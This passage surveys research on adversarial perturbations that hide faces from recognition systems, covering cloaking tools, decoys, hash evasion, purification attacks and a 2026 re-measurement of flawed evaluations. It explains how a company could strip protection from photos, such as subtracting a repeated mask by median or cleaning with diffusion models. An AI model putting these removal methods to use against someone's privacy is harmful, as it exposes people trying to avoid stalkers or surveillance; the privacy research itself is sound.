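In the main tests, Yahn and colleagues altered the probe photo and used it to search a gallery of the same person's ordinary photos and more than 10,000 photos of others. They counted a photo as protected at rank 1 if the closest match showed someone else, and at rank 5 if all five closest matches did. The table gives the average protection rate across six recognition networks for masks computed on each of three surrogates. Each group had 500 people.

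| Surrogate | General public, rank 1 | General public, rank 5 | Celebrities, rank 1 | Celebrities, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 85.4% | 79.3% | 80.9% | 75.3% |
| CosFace | 86.7% | 80.6% | 80.9% | 75.4% |
| Softmax | 88.3% | 83.2% | 81.1% | 75.8% |

These averages are higher than those of the 11 rival methods in the paper, but the comparison is uneven. FaceCloak's nominal budget is 8/255, the same as its rivals', but it rises to 32/255 in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail, where changes are harder to see. Without these two increases and a third refinement, which learns which pixels matter most, FaceCloak's rank-1 average on the general public was 76.6%, compared with 79.4% for the best version of AdvCloak over the same three surrogates. Most of FaceCloak's lead in that group therefore seems to come from the larger changes. Even without the refinements,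 it came within three points of AdvCloak using one photo instead of several, which is a good result.

The celebrity figures are less certain. Yahn and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods. In another table, they also report a rank-1 average of 87.5% for the complete system on celebrities, without explaining why it differs from the 81% above.

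These rates apply to single photos, and as with LowKey, the risk grows with the number of photos. If each altered photo had an independent 19% chance of leading to one of Ana's ordinary photos at rank 1, the chance that at least one of five would do so would be 65% (1 − 0.81⁵), though the true figure is probably lower.

These tests also leave out the case Protego was designed for, where someone searches with one altered photo to find the others. FaceCloak pushes every photo of Ana towards the same distant face and has no term to spread them out, so her altered photos are likely to cluster, and a search with one may well find the rest.

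### The price of repeating a mask

A fixed mask is quick to apply, so Ana can protect a picture at a party and post it straight away, and a phone could do it automatically. But each photo she posts gives the recogniser's operator another sample of the same change. With enough samples, the operator may be able to estimate the mask and subtract it. Protego's texture looks different in every picture, but the operator can line the pictures up with the same face-mapping network that Protego uses.

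Using one mask on all 200 photos also makes them likely to fail together if the company learns to ignore that mask. If Ana instead computes a separate perturbation for each photo, a few will probably fail against next year's network while others still work.

She could reduce this risk by learning several textures and rotating them. Wang and colleagues ran Protego from five different random starting points and got nearly the same protection each time, so spare textures would be easy to make. They didn't test whether a recogniser that had learned one texture could also recognise faces protected by the others. If the textures exploit the same weaknesses in the surrogate models, rotation may add little.

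### Decoys from other people

Masks can't help with photos that Ana posted years ago. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2021) leaves those photos unchanged and tries to push them down the search results. Volunteers alter pictures of themselves so that the embeddings land near Ana's, then post them publicly. When someone searches for Ana, the volunteers' pictures fill the top of the results. Fawkes's decoy accounts work on the same principle, but Ana runs them herself.

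The volunteers can each target a random old photo of Ana, or they can all target the average of her embeddings. In tests with 19 people and 50 photos of each, random targets worked better for short lists of results. With sufficiently large changes, the closest match showed the right person only about 20% of the time, but a list of 100 results always included at least one real photo of the person. Targeting the average worked better for long lists, needed fewer decoys to dilute them, and is easier to organise.

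The number of decoys needed grows with the number of old photos. If the volunteers have the recogniser's network, they need two to four decoys for each unaltered photo. Without it, they need at least five to bring the rate of correct first matches below 50%. On Microsoft's Azure, getting that rate below 10% took 36 decoys per photo, with perturbations about 12 times as large as when the volunteers had the network. If Ana has 200 old photos online, that comes to 7,200 decoys.

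No volunteer should supply too many decoys. If most of the decoys near Ana show one man, a search for her will point to him, and he may suffer the harm the searcher intended for her. The volunteers also need her photos or their embeddings, from which someone could reconstruct her face. Some volunteers may run outdated software or deliberately aim their decoys away from her. As with Fawkes, a social media company could make the decoys centrally, but they would still have to outrank her old photos from other sites.

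Even when the scheme is well run, a stalker who knows Ana's face can look through the results and skip the decoys, which are ordinary-looking pictures of other people, until he reaches a real photo of her. Evtimov and colleagues recommend FoggySight for creating doubt about who is in a picture, but say it is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who need to avoid discovery. The decoys would also fail against a more resistant network, as Fawkes's would.

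### Hiding a picture from its copies

None of these face tools stops a search from finding an identical copy. The same file always produces the same embedding, so if Ana uses one altered photo on two sites, a search with either copy can find the other.

Reverse image search often works with hashes, short codes that represent a picture's content. *Recessive Social Networking*, by Zhang, Zhang and Lin, studies systems in which a neural network turns each picture into a code of 12 to 48 bits. Similar pictures get codes that differ in only a few bits, which makes a large collection quick to search. To protect a picture, the researchers pick a wrong category at random and repeatedly change the pixels to make the network score it higher than the right one. This changes the features the network uses to compute the code, so the code changes too. The process takes about four seconds per picture.

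They measured the results by mean average precision, which is 1 if every search lists all the relevant pictures first. When they had access to the network, it fell from 0.639 to 0.178 on one system and from 0.840 to 0.047 on another. Perturbations computed on the first system also worked on two others, where precision fell from 0.840 to 0.422 and from 0.783 to 0.219 with 48-bit codes. Compressing the altered pictures as JPEGs didn't help the search, and on the first system precision dropped further, to 0.108.

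These experiments used small pictures of ten kinds of object and photos of landmarks, and counted a result as relevant if it belonged to the same category. They show that an altered picture of a dog no longer brings up other dogs. Finding a resized copy of one particular photo is a different task and probably an easier one, because the copy shares almost every detail with the original.

If the method works on copies, it could help Ana even when the original is already online. She could alter her old staff photo before using it on the dating site, so that a search with the dating picture wouldn't lead to her employer. If she used the same altered version on a third site, those two copies would match each other, so she would need a new perturbation for each upload. The protection would also work only if the search engine used, and kept using, a learned hash that responds to the same changes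 as her surrogate model.

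## Removing the perturbation, and building ones that are harder to remove

A company that holds altered photos can clean them and run them through the network it already has, instead of retraining that network or waiting for a better one. Researchers call this cleaning purification. It removes the added perturbation while keeping the face. Like retraining, it works on copies the company made years ago, and most forms of it don't require knowing which tool Ana used.

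Websites compress and resize most uploads, which accidentally removes some of the perturbation. A company can also estimate a mask that Ana has reused on many photos and subtract it. The best-known general method, diffusion purification, adds random noise to a photo and then uses an image generator to turn the result back into a likely clean picture.

### Why fine patterns disappear first

JPEG compression cuts a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mix of patterns, from an even tone to a fine chessboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. People hardly notice errors in the fine patterns, so JPEG uses larger steps for them. At quality 50, the brightness step is 16 for the even tone and 99 for the finest pattern.

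Suppose Ana's perturbation changes every brightness value in a block by 4 levels. If it raises all 64 values, the strength of the even tone rises by 8 × 4 = 32, which is exactly two steps, so JPEG keeps the whole change. If it alternately raises and lowers neighbouring values, most of the change goes into the finest pattern, with a strength of about 26. That is closer to 0 than to 99, so on smooth skin JPEG rounds it to 0.

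Perturbations computed without regard to JPEG tend to end up in the fine patterns of an image. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which studies protection against image generators, reports that only 56.5% of this fine detail survives at quality 50. In face recognition, Wang and colleagues, who retested three tools on Amazon's service and Face++, found that even light compression at quality 90 weakened Fawkes and OPOM. JPEG compression had little effect on LowKey, probably because its objective includes blurred copies.

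Diffusion purification also removes fine patterns first, for a different reason. A diffusion model learns to recover ordinary pictures from noisy ones, so it relies on what pictures usually look like. Take a single pattern whose strength varies from photo to photo, with a typical spread S around its average. The cleaner adds noise with a typical size of σ. If both follow bell curves, the best guess at how far the original was from the average is the noisy value's distance from it, multiplied by

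S² / (S² + σ²).

Broad patterns, such as the shading across a face, vary a lot. With S = 100 and σ = 10, the factor is 0.99, so the cleaner keeps 99% of what Ana added to that pattern. Fine patterns on skin vary little. With S = 2 and the same σ, the factor is 0.04, so the cleaner removes 96% of her change.

The company could also remove the broad changes by adding more noise. At σ = 100, this would remove half of Ana's change to the broad pattern, but also half of what distinguishes her face from an average one in that pattern. Real diffusion models don't treat each pattern separately, and they can remove broad changes that no natural face would have, such as odd blotches.

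### Cleaning in a related task

Much of the recent evidence on purification comes from work on preventing people from editing someone's photos or generating new pictures of them. The percentages don't carry over to recognition, because a generator has to redraw the face, whereas a recogniser only has to match it. But the perturbations are similar, and the purification methods are often the same.

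In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) protected 100 portraits with each of eight tools, then saved the portraits as JPEGs at quality 75 and halved their width and height. They compared fakes made from these portraits with fakes made from unprotected ones, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. One tool, DF-RAP, takes compression by social networks into account and withstood JPEG fairly well. But when shrinking followed compression, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so most of the protection was gone. The scores for the four tools against talking-face videos rose from 0.47–0.54 to 0.65–0.71.

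Sun and colleagues also built a cleaner from these steps. It compresses and shrinks the photo, then uses ready-made restoration networks to redraw the lost detail. It takes about 1.3 seconds per photo, compared with 17 seconds for DiffPure, the standard diffusion purifier. With 1,000 graphics cards, a company could use the cleaner on a billion photos in about two weeks.

In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who train an image generator on a few photos of someone to make fake portraits of that person. The cosine similarity between the generated faces and real photos averaged 0.498 when the attacker used ordinary photos and 0.220 when the photos carried a small protective perturbation. Compressing the protected photos at quality 50 before training raised the similarity to 0.262, and the strongest blur raised it to 0.349. DiffPure raised it to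 0.375, restoring a little over half of what the perturbation had removed.

These averages count a picture as 0 if the software finds no face in it. Cleaning with DiffPure raised the share of generated pictures with a detectable face from 42.5% to 90.6%. Dividing the averages by these shares gives a similarity of about 0.52 per detected face before cleaning and 0.41 after. At this budget, the perturbation therefore worked by leaving more than half of the pictures without a detectable face. The faces that did appear resembled the person about as much as they would have without protection. DiffPure mainly restored the missing faces, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would help a face search.

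Other studies of image generation disagree about whether any perturbation can survive a diffusion model. *Fragile by Design* (2025) found that DiffPure completely defeated two versions of a protective tool, one of which used noise that is normally harder to remove. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) reports that cleaners that regenerate the picture removed most of the protection from every method it compared. *BlurGuard* (2025), which wasn't in that comparison, withstood all seven cleaners its creators tried and sometimes protected pictures better after cleaning. It puts very little of its perturbation into fine detail, which fits the calculation above.

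### Subtracting a repeated mask

Tools that add the same mask to all of Ana's photos give the company another way to clean them. In *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy* (2021), Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues measured how well this cleaning works on a mask of their own. They computed the mask using three small networks, each trained to recognise only ten celebrities, but it also worked on people outside the networks' training data. Clarifai, a commercial service, recognised 87% of the unaltered faces but fewer than 6% of the masked ones.

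To remove the mask, the researchers took the median value at each pixel position across many masked photos. Because the mask is the same in every photo while the faces differ, the median image shows mostly the mask and a blurry average face. They inverted the median image and blended it with each masked photo in roughly equal parts. Clarifai then recognised about 70% of the faces. Ten masked photos were enough to reach this rate, and five were enough to reach 60%.

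The mask was strong and clearly visible, and a fainter one would be harder to estimate. If a pixel position typically varies by 50 levels between photos, the average of n photos is off by roughly 50/√n levels. Getting the error down to 8 levels, the size of a typical faint mask, would take about 40 photos. But the company could first subtract a smoothed copy of each photo from the original, which removes most of the differences between pictures. If only 10 levels of variation remained, two photos would be enough. This method can recover only the fine-grained part of a mask, because subtracting the smoothed copy also removes the broad part.

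Rajabi and colleagues responded by giving each photo its own pattern. The user's software stores about 30 pictures that contain no faces. For each photo, a secret key selects three of them, cuts them into small blocks and shuffles the blocks. The software averages the shuffled pictures into one overlay and blends it with the photo:

altered photo = 0.45 × original + 0.55 × overlay.

With small blocks, Clarifai recognised fewer than 7% of the faces it had recognised before. Taking the median no longer helps, because the photos have no common mask. Blurring and other standard filters also did little to help a second recogniser, DeepFace.

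The recogniser doesn't need to guess the right overlay, which would be infeasible because even ten stored pictures can produce more than 10³¹ different ones. A network trained on 100,000 ordinary pictures of objects and 100,000 pictures with overlays classified 68.5% of new ordinary pictures correctly and 32.1% of those with overlays. Random guessing among the 200 categories would be right 0.5% of the time. The network had therefore learned to recognise objects under many overlays without the key, although it had the advantage of training on overlays made from the same stored pictures.

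These overlays are visible by design. They suit someone who stores photos in the cloud and can restore them almost perfectly with her key. They are much less useful for a profile picture, because more than half of what people would see is a jumble of unrelated blocks.

### Makeup instead of noise

A cleaner removes noise because ordinary photos don't contain it. It is less likely to remove lipstick, which appears in many ordinary photos. Several tools therefore change a face's visible appearance in ways that also mislead a recogniser.

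AMT-GAN (2022) copies the makeup from a reference photo onto Ana's face and adjusts it so that networks match her to another chosen person. CLIP2Protect (2023) works from a written description of the makeup. It represents her photo as internal values in a face generator and changes them until the resulting image fits the description and misleads the surrogate networks. DiffAM (2024) uses one diffusion model to remove any existing makeup and another to apply adversarial makeup.

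Changing a face's appearance does help against simple processing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, compression did not weaken AMT-GAN's protection, and noise weakened it only slightly. But Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of protective perturbations that such tools are still vulnerable to a different recognition network, or to someone who learns to spot the style.

Ana's photos also look less like her. AMT-GAN and CLIP2Protect can add stray marks and alter the background, and CLIP2Protect often puts makeup in the wrong place or gives it the wrong colour. Stronger protection usually requires heavier makeup. Even if the makeup looks natural, a person who never wears any may not want to post pictures of herself in bright pink eyeshadow.

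### Getting a change through a diffusion model

Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, tried to produce natural-looking changes without makeup. An earlier tool, DiffProtect, altered faces inside a diffusion model, but the model's own denoising steps removed part of the protection before the picture was finished. "Purification" in the title means this effect inside the generator Ana uses, not a company cleaning her photo afterwards.

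The software uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and works as follows:

1. Compress Ana's photo into the generator's internal format and run the denoising process backwards for three steps, which gives a slightly noisy version.
2. For each of these steps, learn a list of numbers that guides the generator back to the original photo. These lists take the place of the text description that normally guides it.
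3. Keep the lists fixed, change the noisy version slightly, and let the generator turn it back into a photo.
4. Run this photo through three surrogate networks and measure how far its embeddings are from those of a chosen target person.
5. Change the noisy version again to reduce this distance, and repeat from step 3, 35 times in all.

The quantity to minimise is

λ · (1/3) Σₖ [1 − cos(fₖ(altered), fₖ(target))] + ‖S(altered) − S(original)‖².

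The first part measures the distance from the target on the three surrogates f₁ to f₃. The second part uses S, the generator's self-attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another, so it keeps the shape of Ana's face from drifting towards the target's. Leaving out this part gave stronger protection but less natural pictures.

Without the lists from step 2, the generator would treat Ana's changes as noise and pull the picture back towards an ordinary face. The lists make it reproduce the details of its input more faithfully, including the adversarial ones. In the paper's tests, they helped most when the process started from a noisier version of the picture, which leaves the generator more denoising to do. The alternative of adjusting the picture at each of the three denoising steps raised the protection rate on one network from 91.6% to 93.4%, but the results looked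 less natural and took 23 seconds per photo instead of 15.

Salar and colleagues tested the method on 1,332 photos and four recognition networks, using three as surrogates and the fourth as the recogniser. Their protection rate is the share of altered photos that the recogniser matched to the target person at a false-accept rate of 1%. The table gives averages over all networks and photos. The last column shows the typical change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, calculated from the paper's measure of pixel error.

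| Tool | Kind of change | Protection rate | Structural similarity | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | Noise | 50.1% | 0.92 | 6 |
| AMT-GAN | Makeup | 52.8% | 0.79 | 27 |
| CLIP2Protect | Makeup | 64.9% | 0.60 | 27 |
| DiffAM | Makeup | 77.9% | 0.89 | 24 |
| DiffProtect | Diffusion model | 51.1% | 0.88 | 16 |
| Salar and colleagues | Diffusion model | 79.2% | 0.84 | 10 |

The new method protects only slightly better than DiffAM, and DiffAM did better on the network FaceNet in both photo collections. The new method's main advantage is that it changes the pixels less than half as much. It also scored much better than DiffAM on a standard measure of how closely a set of pictures resembles real photos. None of these measures shows whether Ana's friends would still recognise her. A small change to the shape of her eyes might make her look like a different person, while makeup can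 change many pixels without doing so.

Because impersonation doesn't guarantee dodging, Salar and colleagues aimed for both in a separate test with 500 people, using a computer-generated face as the target so that no real person would be blamed. The protection rate ranged from 85.0% to 90.2% across the four networks, compared with 62.8% to 93.5% for CLIP2Protect. Such rates depend heavily on the match threshold and the front end, so Parlayıcı and colleagues have since re-scored AMT-GAN and DiffAM.

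Salar and colleagues test their protected photos against a recogniser that cleans them first, but only with simple smoothing filters. The strongest filter lowered the protection rate by between 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the network. They describe this as a test against "adaptive adversaries", although smoothing filters aren't adaptive. They didn't test the protected photos against DiffPure or any other outside diffusion purifier.

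The protection may not survive purification by a diffusion model. The lists that stop the generator from removing Ana's changes remain on her computer, so a company would use its own diffusion model without them, and such a model tends to remove exactly the changes that the lists preserved. But the altered photo is also the output of a diffusion model, so it may already look natural enough for another one to leave most of it unchanged. Running DiffPure on the published method's output would settle the question with fairly little effort.

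### Cleaners that learn from the tool

Blur, JPEG and DiffPure do the same thing to every photo, whichever tool Ana used. A company that knows the tool can remove the perturbation better by running the tool on photos of other people and training a network to turn the altered versions back into the originals. Preemptive Reversion, the attack on protected dog photos, also relied on knowing the tool but didn't require any training.

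*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and trained cleaners on face recognition. It assumes the attacker has Ana's altered photos and other people's photos from the web, but not her secret key or the protection software's internal settings. The table gives the share of altered photos that recognition still failed to identify after cleaning. CycleGAN learns from separate collections of altered and ordinary photos, and BINN learns from pairs of the same photo before and after alteration. ARFP is the paper's own tool.

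| Tool | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

After the cleaner was trained on matched pairs, Chameleon kept less than a third of the protection it had shown against DiffPure. A test with DiffPure alone would have made it look fairly safe.

To resist trained cleaners, ARFP trains against one. Its protecting network generates a perturbation that depends on the photo, the user's key and a random number. Training alternates between this network and a second one, which learns to restore the original photos while the protecting network learns to make restoration difficult. Without the restoring network, the protection rate was 93.8% before cleaning but only 24.5% after cleaning with BINN. Without the key, the rate after BINN was 41.2%. With both, it was 91.2%.

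Those figures cover an exchange in which both sides adapt, but only the company can keep adapting after Ana releases her photo. CycleGAN, which learns differently from the rival, already removed more of ARFP's protection than BINN did, though BINN was the stronger attack on the other two tools. The rival's task, reproducing the original pixels, was also harder than a real recogniser's would be. A company only needs an embedding close enough to Ana's, and it could train a cleaner or its recognition network for that alone.

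ARFP also lets Ana recover a close copy of her original photo with the key. If a single bit of the key is wrong, the recovered picture is useless. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that reversible protection gives attackers an additional target, because others can try to undo any change that a trusted person can undo. If the key leaks, Ana can choose a new one for future photos, but anyone who has the old key and the software can restore the photos she has already posted.

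## What a 2026 re-measurement found about reported protection rates

Papers on face protection often report success rates above 90% on networks that were not used to compute the perturbation. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues rescored altered photos, this time preparing each face the way a deployed recogniser does. One standard method's measured protection fell by more than half, while the score of an older tool that had looked weak more than doubled.

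The team checked whether researchers' tests of thirteen protection methods from 2021 to 2026 include the alignment step that deployed systems use, reading the released code where it was available. Only the earliest method, TIP-IM, described by Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020) in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, aligns the face. Seven others shrink the whole image, including the background, to the network's input size. Four crop to the face detector's box but don't align the face inside it, and one paper doesn't document its procedure. Three of the thirteen have no public evaluation script, so the findings about them are less certain.

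These differences make published figures hard to compare. Two papers tested the makeup tool AMT-GAN against the network IRSE50, using the same photo collection and the same nominal thresholds, but one reported 77.0% success and the other 53.3%. Salar and colleagues crop the face when they test impersonation but use the whole photo when they test dodging.

### Scoring the same files twice

The main experiment used 1,000 portraits from the public FFHQ collection and two methods of altering them. MI-FGSM, published in 2018, works like PGD but adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. It may change any pixel value by up to 16/255. SSM-Attack, the researchers' own earlier method, predicts how much each pixel may change and concentrates the changes on the face, where they can reach about 26/255.

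The team computed each perturbation on three of four networks from 2016 to 2019 (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace) and tested it on the fourth. They counted a photo as protected if its similarity to the original fell below the match threshold.

MI-FGSM protected 54.8% of the photos in the usual whole-photo test but 24.4% of the same files when the faces were aligned, a drop of 30.5 points before rounding. SSM-Attack's protection rate fell by only 6.9 points, from 92.9% to 86.0%. A second face detector gave almost the same results.

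The researchers disclose that they have an interest in SSM-Attack doing well. They originally evaluated it with the same flawed test, and the correction lowers its score. Its small loss is also less certain than MI-FGSM's, because it shrinks to 2.1 points when the images are prepared as in other groups' released code. MI-FGSM's loss also depends on preparation, falling from 56% of the measured protection in the main test to 36% when the team recomputed the perturbations with each surrogate's own published preprocessing.

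### Why the same pixels stop working

The crop is an obvious possible cause, because the aligned region covers only 61% of the photo and any perturbation outside it is wasted. To check, the team applied the steps of a real front end to 300 photos, adding one step at a time, and recorded how many points each step added or removed.

| Step | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
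| Resampling at the aligned scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotating the face upright | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Locating landmarks on the altered photo | +1.8 | +3.8 |

Resampling causes most of the loss of protection. The whole-photo test shrinks an image 256 pixels wide to 112, whereas alignment shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to the same size. The face therefore reaches the network at 1.28 times the size the perturbation was designed for, and the new pixels come from different positions in the file.

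A perturbation's effect can depend on which pixels the software keeps when it shrinks a picture. Suppose a perturbation raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8 levels, and the software keeps every second pixel. The network then receives only the raised pixels. If the software starts one pixel further along, the network receives only the lowered ones, which reverses the perturbation's sign. Raising a whole cheek by 8 levels would have the same effect in both cases.

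Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel, or about 1.14 pixels of the original photo, without changing the scale or the crop. MI-FGSM's protection rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5% on IR152 and from 47.5% to 3.0% on IRSE50. SSM-Attack's rate fell by at most 3.5 percentage points on any network.

MI-FGSM lost only 11 points on FaceNet because its perturbations had never matched FaceNet's sampling grid. FaceNet takes 160-pixel inputs, while the other three networks take 112-pixel ones. Some of the apparent transfer between those three networks therefore comes from their shared grid, and a test that resizes every photo identically can't detect this.

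SSM-Attack withstands the shift because most of its energy is in broad patterns, whereas most of MI-FGSM's is in fine ones. However, it is vulnerable to changes in scale. On IR152, it protected 95.3% of the photos when the face was the expected size, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger and 52.3% when it was 1.47 times larger.

The algorithm itself doesn't explain the difference, because MI-FGSM lost much less protection when the team restricted it to a coarse 64 by 64 pattern and enlarged that to fit the photo. The loss from the half-pixel shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2, and the loss from switching to aligned faces fell from 18.6 points to 7.6. But the coarse version protected fewer photos to begin with, 42.9% instead of 59.3% in the whole-photo test. In a separate comparison, concentrating the budget on the face also helped, though the largest changes were twice as large.

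In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) had already found that the choice of face detector affects how well perturbations work. They computed perturbations on the crop from one detector and tested them on crops from six others, using the same recognition network throughout. In the worst cases, LowKey's success fell from 100% to 22%. The formula used to shrink the image made little difference.

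Croft and colleagues also noticed that a perturbation can weaken its own protection by moving the box the detector draws. This raised the similarity between LowKey's photos and their originals from −0.58 to −0.30, even with the same detector. In the 2026 tests, a similar displacement of the landmarks slightly helped the user. This is probably because moving the crop weakens a perturbation tuned to that exact crop more than one tuned to the whole photo.

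Croft and colleagues left alignment out of their study. This probably made the choice of detector look more important than it is in a complete system, where alignment maps the landmarks from any reasonable detector onto the same template.

### A loss that success rates hide

A protection rate near zero can't fall much further, and when the rate is near 100%, a perturbation can weaken a lot before many photos become recognisable. Parlayıcı and colleagues show this by running MI-FGSM with different budgets. The last column is explained below.

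| Budget | Protected, whole photo | Points lost with alignment | Change in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | 2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12/255 | 25.2% | 11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | 22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21/255 | 84.5% | 20.1 | −0.034 |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | 5.2 | −0.028 |

Measured by points lost, the front end's effect is eight times as large at 16/255 as at 8/255, but the underlying similarity scores hardly change. Researchers who test only a very strong perturbation could therefore conclude that alignment makes no difference.

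The researchers' alternative is the paired cosine shift. For each altered photo, let m be the margin by which it escapes a match:

m = τ − cos(altered, original),

where τ is the match threshold. Each front end has its own threshold. Moving from the whole photo to the aligned face changes the margin by

Δm = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (cos_aligned − cos_whole).

An unaltered photo has a cosine of 1 with itself under both front ends, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole. That part has nothing to do with the perturbation. Subtracting it leaves

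Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned.

Suppose the thresholds on IR152 are 0.202 for whole photos and 0.179 for aligned faces. Ana's altered photo has a cosine of 0.15 with her original in the whole-photo test and 0.30 after alignment. Her margin, the threshold minus the cosine, falls from +0.052 to −0.121, a shift of −0.173. The thresholds account for −0.023 of this (0.179 − 0.202) and the perturbation for −0.150 (0.15 − 0.30). A negative shift means the usual test overstated her protection.

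The result is only the difference between two cosines, and the researchers don't present it as a new statistic. It is useful because anyone who rejects their thresholds still has to explain the shift. But Ana can't use it to determine whether a recogniser will identify her, since that depends on a threshold and on who else is in the gallery.

MobileFace's shift also has the opposite sign from the other three networks' shifts in five of six combinations of method and photo collection. For the ordinary perturbations, the researchers attribute about half of this anomaly to MobileFace giving different people unusually similar scores on whole photos.

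On the other three networks, the measure supports the scale explanation. SSM-Attack's average shift was −0.063 on FFHQ but only −0.011 on LADN, where faces already fill the frame much as they do after alignment. MI-FGSM's shift was similar on both, at −0.134 and −0.112, as expected for a perturbation tied to a sampling grid.

### Thresholds copied since 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, which are supposed to keep the false-accept rate at 1%. The earliest use the researchers could date is in code from July 2021, and none of the papers that reuse the thresholds explains where they came from. The researchers tested the thresholds on 500 unaltered FFHQ photos.

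| Network | Copied threshold | 1% threshold, aligned faces | 1% threshold, whole photos | False accepts at copied threshold, aligned | False accepts at copied threshold, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

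The thresholds suit aligned faces reasonably well but are too low for whole photos. A network scores whole photos of different people as more similar because they share backgrounds and framing. FFHQ doesn't record who is in each picture, so the team repeated the check on 500 people with known identities. The copied thresholds gave false match rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photos and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned faces.

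A threshold that is too low understates the success of dodging and overstates the success of impersonation. Suppose Ana's altered photo has a cosine similarity of 0.27 on IRSE50 with both her original photo and a photo of the person she is imitating. At the copied threshold of 0.241, both pairs match, so the dodge counts as a failure and the impersonation as a success. At the correct whole-photo threshold of 0.311, neither pair matches, so the dodge succeeds and the impersonation fails.

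The copied thresholds therefore understate dodging in the whole-photo test and make the loss from alignment look smaller. MI-FGSM appears to lose 19.3 points instead of 30.5, and SSM-Attack 3.2 instead of 6.9. For impersonation, correcting the thresholds cut AMT-GAN's success from 30.2% to 14.1% and that of DiffAM, another makeup tool, from 31.6% to 14.7%. With the corrected thresholds, alignment barely lowered AMT-GAN's success and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points, mostly on MobileFace. The evidence that whole-photo tests inflate protection is therefore limited to dodging.

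The DiffAM result needs some caution because the original paper reports 75.8%, while the re-measurement started from 31.6%. The team ran the published code, and the code's own success counter matched their scoring to within about a point. Using all five reference makeups, as the original study did, closed only 15% of the gap. The researchers don't know what explains the rest, so it would be wrong to simply halve the published figure.

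Even with the right threshold, an impersonation rate is a poor measure of privacy. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that most photos that impersonated someone on an unseen network still matched the original person. The perturbed photo tends to end up close to the other person's decision boundary on the surrogate. Boundaries differ on another network, so the photo may match the other person there while still matching Ana.

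Researchers still use impersonation rates as headline figures. In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) report an average success rate of 84.86% on the same four networks at a nominal false-accept rate of 1%. Their objective also penalises similarity to the original face, but the headline rate includes only matches to the chosen target.

### The tool that did better than its score

TIP-IM computes its perturbation on the aligned 112-pixel face and pastes the result back into the photo. At each step, it tries several target people and moves towards whichever one works best, while also moving away from the original. Yang and colleagues tested it by searching a gallery of about 1,000 people. On networks other than the surrogate, the closest match was a photo of someone else about 80% of the time. They also tried 20 altered photos on a commercial face search from Tencent. The top result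 was one of the ten target people in 6 of the searches, and the top five included at least one of them in 16.

If perturbations depend on the grid they were computed on, TIP-IM should do better with aligned faces than with whole photos. Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded this prediction before running the test, and it was right. TIP-IM's protection rose from 17.8% to 42.9%, a gain of 25.2 points before rounding, and gains on individual networks ranged from 13.6 to 40.6 points. These rates aren't comparable with the original 80%, because they measure how often a protected image fails to match its own original at a set threshold, while the 80% measures how often the correct person drops out of first place in a search.

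The usual test can therefore rank tools in the wrong order. In a comparison of four methods on 300 photos, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points on whole photos but fell within the range of the other three on aligned faces. The reversal remained when TIP-IM and MI-FGSM had the same budget and number of steps, with a cosine shift of +0.184 for TIP-IM and −0.046 for MI-FGSM. TIP-IM still does more computation per step because it tries ten targets. The run also differed from the original settings in a few respects, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

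TIP-IM also came last in Salar and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section. That comparison used unaligned crops and the copied thresholds, but it measured impersonation, so the 25-point correction can't be applied to it.

### Newer networks

The remedy is to compute the perturbation through the front end by backpropagating through the alignment, as LowKey did in 2021. Parlayıcı and colleagues also shift the landmarks slightly at random, because different detectors place them about three pixels apart. They align the face in only about half of the steps and use the whole photo in the rest, so that the perturbation works on both aligned faces and whole photos.

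The table shows how many FFHQ photos each method protected. The three newer networks come from InsightFace, a public face recognition library, and none of the methods used them as surrogates.

| Method | Older networks, whole photo | Older networks, aligned | Newer networks, whole photo | Newer networks, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| MI-FGSM, computed with alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
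| SSM-Attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| SSM-Attack, computed with alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

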